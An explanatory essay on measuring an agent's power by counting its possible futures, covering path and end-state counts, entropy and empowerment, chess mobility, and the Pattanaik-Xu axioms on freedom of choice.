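# Measuring an Agent's Power by Counting Its Possible Futures

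## Possible futures and power: the basic notions

An agent is anything that chooses actions and so affects what happens next, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. Its power is roughly its ability to bring about outcomes, and one simple way to measure that ability is to count the different futures open to it. A prisoner in a locked cell can sit, stand, pace or sleep. A free person can do all of that and also leave town, take a job or visit a friend. The free person has more possible futures and, most people would say, more power.

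Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from the same intuition. They note that people would rather be free than imprisoned, and would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, because it is good to be prepared for future needs. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, observe that physical restraint makes most goals harder to pursue, and they define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Philosophers call this the dispositional view, in which power lies in what an agent could do, whether or not it does it, so a free person who spends the whole day in bed gives up no power.

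Counting an agent's possible futures is attractive because it requires no knowledge of what the agent wants. AI safety researchers would like such a measure to help them recognise an AI system that is amassing power and track how much power people keep as such systems spread through society (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*). Whether the count measures power depends on what goes into it, and specifying that exactly requires some vocabulary.

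### States, actions and trajectories

Picture a floor of nine squares, three by three, with a wall around it. Number the squares from 1 to 9, row by row from the top left, so that 5 is the centre and 2 lies just north of it. An agent stands on one of the squares. At each step it takes one of five actions: go north, east, south or west, or stay. Walking into the wall leaves it where it was. (Salge and colleagues illustrate their own measure on a larger maze of this kind, ten squares by ten, with inner walls.)

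A *state* is a complete description of the agent's situation at one moment. On this floor, the number of the agent's square is enough. If there is also a door that is either open or locked, the state has to record that too, which turns 9 states into 18. The modeller decides how much detail a state includes, and any count of futures depends on that decision.

A *transition probability*, written P(s′ | s, a), is the probability that an agent in state s that takes action a will be in state s′ at the next step. On a dry floor, all these probabilities are 0 or 1. For example, P(2 | 5, north) = 1. An environment where each action has one certain result is *deterministic*. On an icy floor, a step might succeed with probability 0.8, and otherwise the agent slips and stays in place. Then P(2 | 5, north) = 0.8 and P(5 | 5, north) = 0.2, and the environment is *stochastic*, meaning that the result of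 an action is partly random.

In both versions, the next state depends only on the present state and the action, never on how the agent got there. Such a model is called a Markov decision process. It usually also includes a *reward function*, a rule that gives each state a numerical score for how good it is for a given goal. Turner and colleagues begin with a version without rewards, and counting futures doesn't require them either.

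A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Examples are "always go north" and "toss a coin, go north on heads and stay on tails". A *trajectory*, or path, is the sequence of states that follows from a starting state over a number of steps. The *horizon* is the number of future steps that a measure covers.

Take the policy "always go north" from square 5 with a horizon of two steps. On the dry floor it produces one trajectory, (5, 2, 2), since the wall stops the second step. On the ice there are three:

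- (5, 2, 2), with probability 0.8
- (5, 5, 2), a slip and then a successful step, with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- (5, 5, 5), two slips, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Each figure is the product of the transition probabilities along the path. If the policy is random, the product also includes the probabilities of its actions.

A trajectory records states but not actions. From square 2, going north and staying lead to the same trajectory, so an agent with many actions need not have many futures. We consider whole trajectories, not only their final states, because people can care about the route. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of the goal "never enter the room". The final state doesn't show whether this goal was met unless it also includes a record of the past.

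The number of possible futures depends heavily on the horizon. An agent at the centre of the floor can reach a corner in two steps but not in one. Similarly, a prisoner with one day left to serve looks confined if the horizon is an hour, but not if it is a week. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that their measure ignores effects beyond the horizon, and so does a count of possible futures.

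A state or trajectory is *reachable* if at least one policy gives it a probability above zero, however small. If the ice let a step succeed only once in a million tries, square 2 would still be reachable from square 5 in one step, as it is on the dry floor. The path count is the number of distinct trajectories reachable within the horizon, so it gives a one-in-a-million trajectory as much weight as a certain one.

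### Entropy and mutual information

Several alternatives to the count use probabilities directly, and they borrow two quantities from information theory. *Entropy* is the average uncertainty about a random outcome before anyone has seen it. For an outcome X whose possible values x have probabilities p(x), the formula is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½, each of which contributes ½ × 1, so its entropy is 1 bit. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten also has two outcomes, but its entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits: anyone who bets on heads will usually be right, so there is less to be uncertain about. A two-headed coin has an entropy of zero.

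The entropy of a fair die is log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits. If the die is loaded so that it shows a six half the time and each other face one time in ten, the entropy falls to about 2.16 bits, although all six faces can still come up. Entropy equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes when all of them are equally likely, and is smaller otherwise.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

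I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The last term is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once you know X. Suppose a friend rolls a fair die out of sight and reports only whether the number is even. The report cuts six possibilities to three, so it provides log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit of information about the roll. If the friend misreports one time in ten, the report provides only 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing the roll provides as much information about the report as the report does about the roll.

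When we measure power, X is the agent's action and Y is what happens afterwards. For example, two machines might each have one button marked "heads" and another marked "tails". The first lays a coin on the table with the chosen side up. The second tosses the coin whichever button a person presses. If the person presses the two buttons equally often, the coin on the table has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, so entropy alone doesn't show whether the outcome was chosen or random. The mutual information between button and coin does, because it is 1 bit for the first machine and zero for the second.

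Mutual information depends on how the person behaves. Somebody who always presses "heads" on the obedient machine creates none, because the coin never varies, even though both buttons work. Empowerment, the measure named in the title of Salge and colleagues' paper, avoids this problem by taking the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could create.

### Four rooms

Four imaginary rooms are enough to show how the main measures of power differ. In each room, the agent takes a single step: it presses one button and reaches some outcome. A trajectory therefore consists of the starting state and that outcome, so counting futures means counting outcomes. The agent knows what every button does and can press any of them.

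| Room | Buttons | What a button does |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | 4 | Leads for certain to its own outcome |
| Dice | 4 | Gives one of 16 outcomes at random, each with probability 1/16, whichever button it is |
| Long-shot | 4 | Gives the same dull outcome with probability 0.97 and the button's own special outcome with probability 0.03 |
| Sand | 1,024 | Produces for certain its own arrangement of sand, different from all the others, about which nobody cares |

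The Doors room might open onto a garden, a library, a kitchen and a street. In the Dice room, the choice of button doesn't change what is likely to follow. Each button in the Long-shot room has its own special outcome, but someone who pressed the same button every day would get that outcome only about eleven times a year. The Sand room is based on *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), an essay written for a research contest on agency. The essay warns that one could inflate a count of reachable states by giving a person astronomically many ways to rearrange the sand of a desert.

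People disagree about how much power rooms like these four give an agent, and psychologists have measured some of the disagreement. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) had 71 people each make 132 choices between two virtual rooms, picking the one they would rather be in to collect gold. A gold coin would appear at random on one of the outer squares of a three-by-three room. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and in how randomly each action worked. Participants knew that the experimenter would afterwards pick the best action available in the room, so their own skill did not matter.

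The number of available actions best explained the choices of 17 of the participants. For another 50, the best explanation was a measure that Modirshanechi and colleagues propose, which can be adjusted to favour rooms where many squares are *possibly* reachable or rooms where squares are *certainly* reachable. About two thirds of these 50 leaned towards possibility and one third towards certainty. The choices of the remaining four fitted no simple rule. So what people find natural will not decide between the Doors room and the Long-shot room. The experiment has no bearing on the Sand room, since every outer square was equally likely to hold gold and no outcome was known in advance to be worthless.

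### Three questions in one count

Some of the disagreement arises because a count of futures mixes three questions: what can happen, what the agent can bring about, and what is worth bringing about.

*What can happen* includes every outcome that chance could produce. If the prisoner from the opening example has a die, ten throws can come out in 6¹⁰ ways, more than 60 million. If the states record the throws, each sequence is a different reachable future, but the prisoner still can't leave the locked cell.

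*What the agent can bring about* depends on whether its choice makes a difference and how dependable that difference is. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, hold that a person has more power when choosing between two certain outcomes than when choosing between two coin tosses. They rank the certain choice higher even though, as they explain in an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), it has only two possible outcomes and the tosses have four between them. They require any good measure of power to give this ranking, but they don't derive the requirement from a deeper principle. A person who values long shots could reject it, and the participants who leaned towards possibility in the gold-collecting game perhaps would.

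An agent may also fail to achieve a possible outcome because it doesn't know how. A short sequence of turns will solve a Rubik's cube from any position, but most people holding one don't know the sequence. The 2023 essay uses this example and another about three stars orbiting one another. A slight push now would change the stars' arrangement in the distant future, but nobody could predict how. Each of these results counts as reachable because some policy leads to it, even though the agent can't tell which one. The four-rooms example avoids this difficulty because the agent knows what its buttons do.

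*What is worth bringing about* depends on somebody's goals. According to the same essay, a million new ways to make yourself suffer would add nothing to your power, because you have no intention of using them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies, so a measure that rewards every sort of influence will also reward influence over the dust. Excluding the dust requires some view of which outcomes a person could want, and the attraction of counting was that it did without one.

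The rooms separate these matters. Many things can happen in the Dice room, but the agent has no control over which of them do. In the Sand room, the agent decides everything, but to no purpose. The Long-shot room is harder to classify. Pressing a button there raises the chance of its special outcome from zero to 3%, and it is not obvious whether that is enough to say that the agent can bring the outcome about.

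## Counting the states and trajectories an agent can reach

The Long-shot room is easy to handle when counting futures, because any future with a probability above zero counts. It is harder to decide whether to count the situations the agent could end up in or the routes it could take to reach them, and the two totals often differ enormously.

### Two counts

The *end-state count* of a state s is the number of distinct states an agent can reach from s in exactly n steps, where n is the horizon. The *path count*, written Nₙ(s), is the number of possible n-step trajectories that start at s. *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, 2019) uses REACH(s, t) for the set of states reachable from s in exactly t steps. *Fractal AI* (Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester, 2018) calls such a set a "causal slice" and the set of all paths up to the horizon a "causal cone".

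An agent on an infinite grid without walls must move one square north, east, south or west at each step. The four moves always lead to different squares, so ten steps give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible trajectories. Many of these end on the same square, because going north and then east leads to the same place as going east and then north.

To count the end squares, let x be how far east the agent has gone and y how far north, and track x + y and x − y. Every move raises or lowers each number by one, and the four moves are the four possible combinations. After ten steps, each number can have any of 11 values (−10, −8, and so on up to 10), so there are 11² = 121 possible end squares. An eleventh step would quadruple the number of trajectories but raise the number of end squares only to 144.

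In the four rooms the agent takes a single step, so both counts give the same scores: 4 for the Doors room, 16 for the Dice room, 5 for the Long-shot room and 1,024 for the Sand room. The Long-shot room's score includes the dull outcome. The Dice room scores four times as high as the Doors room, although its outcomes are pure chance.

### Calculating them

Nobody has to list a million trajectories to count them. Every trajectory from s begins with a step to some next state s′ and continues with a shorter trajectory from there. So a state's path count is the sum of the path counts of its successors, with one step fewer to go:

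Nₙ(s) = Σ Nₙ₋₁(s′), with N₀(s) = 1

The sum includes each successor once, even if several actions lead to it. Turner similarly merges actions that have the same result.

On the dry floor of nine squares, where the agent may also stay in place, a corner has three successors (itself and two neighbours), the middle square of an edge has four and the centre has five. These are the one-step path counts. The corner's two-step count is the sum of its successors' one-step counts, 3 + 4 + 4 = 11.

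| Steps | Paths from corner | Paths from edge | Paths from centre | End states from corner | End states from edge | End states from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 11 | 15 | 21 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 41 | 58 | 81 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 157 | 221 | 313 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Matrix multiplication gives the same counts for all states at once. Let A have a row and a column for every state, with a 1 wherever the agent can get from the row's state to the column's state in one step, and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of Aⁿ is then the number of n-step trajectories from the row's state to the column's state. In A², for example, the row for the corner square 1 is (3, 2, 1, 2, 2, 0, 1, 0, 0). Its entries add up to 11, the path count, and six of them are above zero, so the end-state count is 6.

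The matrix A weights all possible moves equally because it has a 1 for each of them, whatever its probability, so A is the same for the icy floor as for the dry one.

### Horizon, dead ends and detail

By the fourth step the end-state count is nine everywhere on the small floor, so it no longer distinguishes the centre from a corner. The path count keeps growing, but it has a similar weakness. In a connected world, where the agent can get from any state to any other, the path counts of all states grow at the same long-run rate. If square B is k steps from square A, an agent on A can walk to B and then follow any trajectory available from B, so A's count for n + k steps is at least B's count for n steps.

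On the nine squares, each further step eventually multiplies every path count by about 3.83, the largest eigenvalue of A, and the centre still has about twice as many trajectories as a corner. In base-2 logarithms, which make the count comparable with measures in bits, the centre's lead is one bit out of a total of about 194 at a horizon of a hundred steps.

States differ more when some moves are irreversible, and counting trajectories can then rank them in the opposite order from counting end states. For example, suppose one agent is in a pair of connecting rooms and can stay or switch at every step. Another is on a landing with five doors and has to go through one, which locks behind it for good. After three steps, the first agent has 2³ = 8 possible trajectories and two possible end states, while the second has five of each. The connecting rooms therefore rank higher by trajectories, but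 the landing ranks higher by end states. With a horizon of one or two steps, the landing ranks higher by both counts.

After 20 steps, the agent in the connecting rooms has more than a million possible trajectories, all of which consist of staying in or moving between the same two rooms. This hardly seems like a million-fold increase in power. Turner's paper removes most of these trajectories by considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state, which leaves three endless trajectories: stay, switch once and then stay, or alternate forever. It then discards alternating as redundant, because alternating is never the single best plan, whatever value one assigns to each room. Two possibilities remain, one for each room. The result is no longer a pure count, because it depends on which trajectories a goal could make worthwhile.

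Turner also gives an example in which the answer depends on how much the future matters. One state offers two options immediately, and another offers three after a one-step wait. The first state scores higher if the count has a horizon of one step, and the second scores higher if the horizon is two steps. Turner's own measure replaces the sharp horizon with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the weight of each successive step. In his example, it ranks the second state higher only if γ is above ⅔.

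The path count and the end-state count treat dead ends, such as the landing's locked rooms, differently. A trajectory that enters a dead end can continue in only one way, so moves that lead there get a lower path count, and the gap widens as the horizon grows. The end-state count treats a dead end like any other state. If a robot can fall and break at forty places in a factory, and the state records where the wreck lies, the wrecks add forty to the count. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester deal with this by classing a state as "dead" if the agent's choices there no longer affect what happens, and giving it a reward of zero. In their example of a pole balanced on a cart, pushing the wrong way leads only to the fallen pole, while pushing the right way keeps many futures open.

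The level of detail matters just as much. If the modeller divides every square of the open floor into four smaller ones and lets the agent take steps half as long but twice as often, the agent moves no faster than before but now has 4²⁰ trajectories, about 1.1 trillion, and 441 end squares. This needn't upset comparisons if the modeller treats the whole world the same way, but uneven detail can reverse them. For example, a prisoner whose state records the direction he faces, to the nearest degree, has 360 possible end states without leaving his cell, while a free person described only by the town she is in may well have fewer.

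The choice of detail is less arbitrary if we count only differences that the agent could perceive. Charlesworth and Turner (a different Turner from the one above) do this in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion* (2019). Each of their simulated agents sees the others through a simple retina and moves to maximise the number of different views it expects to be able to reach within the horizon. The agents begin to move together, much like groups of animals. According to *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), this rule makes agents align and stay close together, while agents that each maximise their own empowerment form bands heading in opposite directions. The measure may not explain the whole difference, since the empowerment agents also move and perceive in a continuous world and don't search a fixed tree of discrete views.

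### Estimating a count by simulation

In a large world, even the recursion may have too many states to handle. One shortcut is to simulate many random runs and count the different futures that turn up, but this weights futures by their probability instead of equally.

Of the 1,048,576 possible ten-step trajectories on the open floor, 63,504 return to the starting square, but only one ends ten squares due north. A sample of 1,000 random walks will therefore mostly miss the outermost end squares, reaching about 71 of the 121 on average. The sample is useless for estimating the number of trajectories. Almost every walk is a new trajectory, so the estimate would be about 1,000 even if the true number were a trillion.

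Chance in the environment has the same effect. Somebody who presses random buttons 20 times in the Long-shot room has a 54% chance of seeing only the dull outcome, and would then estimate the count at one instead of five. More presses would correct the error, but an outcome with a probability of one in a million takes about a million tries to find. So a sampled count mostly measures the futures that are fairly likely when the agent acts at random. *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), which describes another model of moving groups, explicitly weights each view by how often it occurs on the simulated paths, and the agents maximise an entropy instead of a count.

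Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester's search algorithm, Fractal Monte Carlo, samples in a less naive way. It starts a swarm of simulated "walkers" from the agent's present state. Each walker takes a random first action, remembers it, and goes on moving at random. At every step, the algorithm

1. measures each walker's distance from another walker picked at random
2. gives the walker a score, Rᵅ × distance, where R is the reward of its current state and α sets how much reward matters
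3. compares this score with that of a second randomly picked walker and, if it is lower, may move the walker to the other's position, where it also takes over the other's remembered first action.

At the horizon, the share of walkers that store each first action determines what the agent does. Because distance from other walkers raises a walker's score, walkers tend to move from crowded regions to sparse ones. This partly offsets the bias of plain random simulation, but a future that no walker has reached still has no influence on the agent's choice.

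Setting α to zero removes the reward. Hernández Cerezo and Duran Ballester say the agent then acts to increase the number of different futures it can reach, which produces an autopilot that can keep a plane out of danger almost indefinitely. They also describe this mode as maximising an entropy and as nearly equivalent to maximising empowerment. These quantities are equal only in special cases. For example, the logarithm of the number of reachable end states equals empowerment in a deterministic world, but not in general. The algorithm never computes a literal count.

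Its results on Atari video games were impressive for 2018. Its inventors reported that it matched or beat the best earlier planning algorithms on all 50 games they tried, with far fewer simulated steps per decision. But it had a perfect simulator of each game, and by default it gives reward as much weight as distance, so we can't tell from the scores how much of its success came from keeping futures open.

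### Mobility in chess

Chess offers a better test, because researchers could compare a simple count with the results of real games. A player's *mobility* is roughly the number of moves available, which is a count of futures one move ahead. In *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, Slater (1950) proposed it as a simple measure a computer could use to judge a position. In 78 tournament games that ended in a win by the 40th move, the winners had more legal moves on average, and their lead grew as the game went on. In 380 games where neither side was ahead in material at the 20th move, players with a greater lead in mobility had better results, and the relationship was roughly linear.

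Mobility predicted the results of individual games less well. When Slater used it at the 20th move to sort games into wins, draws and losses, his errors totaled 63 points per hundred games, compared with 89 for random guessing. (The figure for guessing fits a scale on which mistaking a win for a draw counts as one point and mistaking it for a loss counts as two.) Adding the material balance reduced the errors to 55 points, and Slater called the efficiency "rather low".

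Alan Turing raised a more basic objection in the printed debate, MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing's *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. He accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who was ahead but denied that a player should therefore try to maximise it. He said one might as well study the laundry of successful men and conclude that the way to get ahead is to send many shirts to the wash. Slater replied that mobility can't be a by-product of strategic advantage, because a lead in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of that advantage. The timing doesn't rule out a by-product, since good play could produce mobility early and a winning position later.

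The statistician I. J. Good added that mobility neglects tactics, and Slater agreed that a computer would have to analyse forcing moves separately. A queen sacrifice that forces checkmate usually reduces the player's mobility but wins the game. The count also can't distinguish checkmate from stalemate, which is a draw, because both leave the opponent without a legal move.

The exact definition of mobility seems to matter less. Hartmann, who analysed 60,177 positions from grandmasters' games, notes that some people count legal moves, others count squares attacked, and others count *distinct* squares attacked. A square attacked by two pieces counts twice under the second definition and once under the third, much as a place reached by two routes adds two to the path count but one to the end-state count. Hartmann reports that these counts all correlate highly. Chess programmers still use mobility,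 normally alongside other measures. Even OliThink, which the Chessprogramming wiki presents as an extreme case, combines it with material.

### "Increase the number of choices"

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, told an audience of family therapists that the ethical rule is always to act "so as to increase the number of choices" (von Foerster, 1991, *Ethics and Second-Order Cybernetics*). Some researchers have since presented the maximisation of future states as a computational version of this rule. *The relationship of future state maximization and von Foerster's ethical imperative* criticises that connection and the grouping of empowerment and several other principles under one name.

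Sweeting's *Undeciding the Decidable* finds the rule of limited help as ethics where there is conflict or inequality, or where people have to act together. A count for a single agent has the same limitation, since it doesn't show who loses choices when that agent gains them.

Von Foerster apparently meant viable alternatives, each a way to act effectively given one's goals, rather than a bare count. Pangaro, in *Invitation to Recursioning*, recalls from conversations with him that he disliked hearing his rule paraphrased with the word "options", because it suggested a large number of arbitrary variations. By von Foerster's standard, the 1,024 arrangements in the Sand room would hardly count as choices.

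## The argument that all options count equally

Economists have an argument for giving all options equal weight. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), writing about freedom of choice, found that if we accept three plausible assumptions, the only way to rank sets of options is by how many options each contains. They were unhappy with this result and called counting a "naive principle", and economists and philosophers have argued ever since about which assumption to give up.

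### Three axioms and a proof

The theorem concerns *opportunity sets*. An opportunity set is a finite list of options from which the agent picks exactly one, such as {garden, library, kitchen, street} in the Doors room. Write A ≻ B if set A offers more freedom than set B, A ∼ B if they offer the same, and A ≽ B if A offers at least as much. As Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) set them out in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, the assumptions, or axioms, are:

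- *No choice*: any two sets with a single option offer equal freedom, so {x} ∼ {y}. Someone with only one option has no choice, whatever that option is.
- *Expansion*: two options offer more freedom than one of them alone, so {x, y} ≻ {x}.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change their ranking. If x is in neither set, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}.

If the ranking is also transitive (if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C), it must rank by number of options, so A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

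The proof first shows that swapping one option in a set, a, for an option outside it, b, doesn't change how much freedom the set offers. The no-choice axiom gives {a} ∼ {b}. By independence, the two sides stay equal when we add the rest of the set to both, one option at a time. Repeated swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so all sets of the same size offer equal freedom.

The second step shows that adding an option always raises a set's rank. Expansion gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and independence again lets us add any further options to both sides without changing the ranking. A larger set therefore ranks above any smaller one.

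In the example of the four rooms, the argument implies that the Sand room offers more freedom than the Doors room. The four doors offer as much freedom as any four arrangements of sand, because four swaps turn one set into the other. The Sand room has another 1,020 arrangements, and each adds some freedom. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has to reject at least one axiom.

The theorem provides only a ranking, though. It doesn't imply that the Sand room offers 256 times as much freedom as the Doors room, and the logarithm of the count would fit the axioms equally well.

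Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakened the axioms in turn to test how much each contributes. If adding a second option must not reduce freedom but need not increase it, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all sets are equal. If independence also works in one direction only, so that adding an option to both sets preserves "at least as much freedom" but removing one need not, the possible rankings are counts that stop at some ceiling. With a ceiling of four, for example, the Sand room and the Doors room tie.

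The no-choice axiom makes all options interchangeable, so none can count for more than another. Foster concludes that the theorem applies only to the narrow case of measuring freedom when we know nothing that would distinguish one option from another. In that case, we can do little except count the options.

The case for adding up options is separate from the case for giving them the same weight. Barberà and colleagues describe a result by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy about people who compete for scarce options. It assumes that an additional option always increases freedom and that merely reallocating options among people can't make everybody freer. Under these assumptions, each option has a numerical weight, and the set with the larger total offers more freedom. The weights need not be equal.

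### Near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves pointed out a problem with similar options. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts their example, in which someone who can already travel in a blue car gains the option of a red one. The red car adds a full option to the count.

The problem lies mainly in independence. The no-choice axiom makes {train} and {blue car} equal, and if we add a red car to both, independence makes {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} equal too. Yet the first set offers a choice of how to travel, while the second offers only a choice of colour. How much the red car adds depends on what else is available, but independence doesn't allow for this. Giving the options unequal weights doesn't help, because the red car would still have the same weight in both sets.

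In a paper from 2000, Pattanaik and Xu proposed classifying options as similar or dissimilar, without reference to anyone's preferences, and counting groups of similar options. The two cars then form one group, while the train and the red car form two. *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice* (Lahiri, 2001) shows that this ranking is the only one that satisfies the no-choice axiom and two axioms adapted to the similarity relation. So a ranking can discount duplicates and still treat all single-option sets as equal. But similarity here is all or nothing, so a bus counts either as no different from a car or as different from it as a yacht is.

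Measures of diversity allow degrees. The economist Martin Weitzman, who had the conservation of species in mind, built one from distances: a new member adds its distance from the nearest existing member. If the two cars are 1 unit apart and the train is 10 units from each, the red car adds 1 to a set that contains the blue car and 10 to a set that contains only the train. (For larger sets the total can depend on the order in which members join, so Weitzman's definition takes the order that gives the largest total.)

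Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe instead add up the weights of all the attributes found in the set, counting each attribute once. If "is a car" and "is a train" weigh 10 each, and being a particular vehicle weighs 1, then the blue car alone scores 11, the two cars together score 12, and the train and the red car together score 22.

These measures handle duplicates well, but someone has to choose the distances or attributes. Treating all the arrangements in the Sand room as near-duplicates is already close to a judgement about what people care about.

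### Worthless options

Options that differ in every relevant way may still be bad. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagines going home from the office. In one case he is only allowed to hop home on one leg, and in the other he is only allowed to walk normally. The no-choice axiom implies that he is equally free in both cases, which he considers absurd because he would choose to walk. Barberà and colleagues note that the example also counts against expansion, since being allowed to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

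The Sand room is Sen's example on a larger scale. If one arrangement of sand that nobody cares about offers as much freedom as a door to the garden, then the swaps in the proof are valid, and a thousand such arrangements offer more freedom than four doors.

The other extreme is to judge a set only by the agent's favourite option in it. Adding the option to hop then changes nothing, but neither does adding any other option the agent would not choose. In Foster's example, Jill is a graduate whose favourite occupation is civil engineering. On this measure, she has as much freedom if engineering is the only career open to her as she has with a wide range of attractive careers. Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu explored compromises, such as ranking sets by their best option and using the number of options to break ties. This ranks the Doors room above the Sand room, but the number of options matters only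 in a tie.

Jones and Sugden consider what reasonable people might want in the agent's position, instead of what the agent wants. They call an option significant if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to every other option in the set. Adding a significant option should increase freedom, and adding an insignificant one should leave it unchanged.

Together these two principles contradict the no-choice axiom, which Jones and Sugden had proposed before Pattanaik and Xu. Suppose that every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Walking is then a significant addition to hopping, so {walk, hop} ≻ {hop}. Hopping is an insignificant addition to walking, so {walk, hop} ∼ {walk}. Therefore {walk} ≻ {hop}, but the no-choice axiom requires {walk} ∼ {hop} because each set contains only one option.

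Sen would drop the no-choice axiom. Sugden later questioned the principle about significant additions instead. If freedom is valuable because difficult decisions develop a person's faculties, as John Stuart Mill thought, then adding an obviously better fourth option may reduce freedom, because the person no longer needs to deliberate over the other three. So which axiom to give up depends partly on why we value freedom.

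Whether a "reasonable person" count works depends on its details. In one version, which Barberà and colleagues attribute to Pattanaik and Xu, the score is the number of options that are best in the set according to at least one reasonable preference. This only partly solves the hopping case, because walking plus hopping scores 1, as it should, but hopping alone also scores 1. The rule also fails in the Sand room if ties count as best. Since nobody cares about the sand, all 1,024 arrangements tie for first and all of them count.

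Foster's own rule does better by counting every option, available or not, that the set can *match*. A set matches an option if, under every reasonable preference, the set contains something at least as good. A set containing only walking matches both walking and hopping, so it scores 2, while a set containing only hopping scores 1.

Suppose every reasonable person prefers any of the four doors to any sand, and each door is somebody's favourite. The Doors room can then match all 1,028 outcomes. A room with only the garden door can match 1,025, the garden and all the sand, and the Sand room can match only its own 1,024. This order seems right, but the totals are nearly equal, so the numbers mean little by themselves.

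Under Foster's rule, the plain count is right when every possible ranking of the options is reasonable. Any option missing from a set might then be somebody's favourite, so the set matches only the options it contains, and its score is the number of those options.

Kenneth Arrow's proposal, like Kreps's work on flexibility, assumes that agents may be unsure of their future preferences. It assigns a probability to each possible preference and averages the value of the best available option across those preferences. Foster notes that this can produce the same ranking as counting the options if all preference orderings are equally likely.

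But suppose an option's value is how high the agent ranks it in a long list. On average, a single option lies halfway up the list, the better of two lies two thirds of the way up, and the best of four lies four fifths of the way up. More options are always better here, but each one adds less than the last. The argument also applies only when we don't know what the agent will want, so it doesn't apply to the Sand room, where we know that nobody wants any of the outcomes.

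Patrick Suppes, a philosopher who had also worked on axioms for freedom, suggested using entropy, which measures the uncertainty about which option the person will choose. If Sen walks home on 999 days out of 1,000 and hops on the other, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, so the option to hop adds almost nothing to the measure.

However, somebody who always goes to the garden would score zero in the Doors room even though all four doors are open. This conflicts with the dispositional view that an agent doesn't lose power by not using it. An agent can also score highly by choosing among near-duplicates or worthless options. A person who tosses a coin to choose between the red car and the blue one has 1 bit of freedom on this measure, and a person who picks a sand arrangement at random has 10 bits.

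### Freedom apart from welfare

Defenders of counting can reply that Sen has confused being free with being well off. A person who may only walk home is better off than one who may only hop, but each has only one option.

Carter (1999) argues in *A measure of freedom* that liberals who want to increase or equalise freedom must assume that a person can have more or less of it overall. He calls freedom "non-specifically valuable", meaning that it has value beyond the combined value of being free to do particular things. He therefore wants a purely empirical measure that does not weight options by how good they are.

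This answer is coherent for a theory of freedom but works less well for power. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense depends on the goals an agent can achieve, and arranging sand serves only goals about sand, which by assumption nobody has. We can therefore call the person in the Sand room very free without expecting them to achieve much.

Hillel Steiner's measure is the simplest of this empirical kind. According to Barberà and colleagues, he starts with a list of actions and divides the number a person is free to take by the total. If the list consists of the outcomes of the Doors and Sand rooms, the Sand room scores 1,024/1,028, or 99.6%, and the Doors room scores 0.4%. For a fixed list, this gives the same ranking as the plain count.

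Carter counts combinations of actions, because somebody who can visit both Rome and Paris is freer than somebody who can visit either but not both. He measures actions in equal units of space and time, so that redescribing the same action doesn't inflate the total.

Carter gives options equal weight however good or bad they are, but he does weight them by probability. Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, reports that Carter's overall freedom aggregates the probabilities that nobody will prevent each action. For example, if the police would probably stop someone from shouting a slogan outside a government office, the freedom to shout it there counts for less than if they would certainly allow it. In the Long-shot room, the same idea would make each special outcome count for 0.03 instead of 1, though the obstacle there is chance and not another person.

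Carter's measure takes the probabilities as given, and Braham proposes a way to obtain them. In his example, one member of a group of four needs the consent of at least two of the others to do something. If all three refuse, none of them is solely responsible, because she would still be one consent short if any one of them changed their mind. Braham therefore attributes prevention to groups and measures her freedom by the probability that she belongs to a group able to guarantee the action. If each of the others independently consents with probability 0.9, her freedom is 0.972.

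Measures of freedom like Braham's deliberately leave out natural obstacles. Braham would not call a mountaineer stuck in a crevasse unfree, because no one is preventing her from leaving. But she has lost power, and a count of her possible futures reflects that loss.

### When the axioms hold

The weak form of expansion, in which an extra option never reduces freedom, is the easiest axiom to defend. Even this form assumes that the agent makes the choice and that considering more options takes little effort. Barberà and colleagues point out that if a random device makes the choice, anyone who prefers x to y will prefer {x} to {x, y}. Foster adds a worse case, in which the agent's mortal enemy makes the choice and every extra option gives the enemy another way to hurt the agent.

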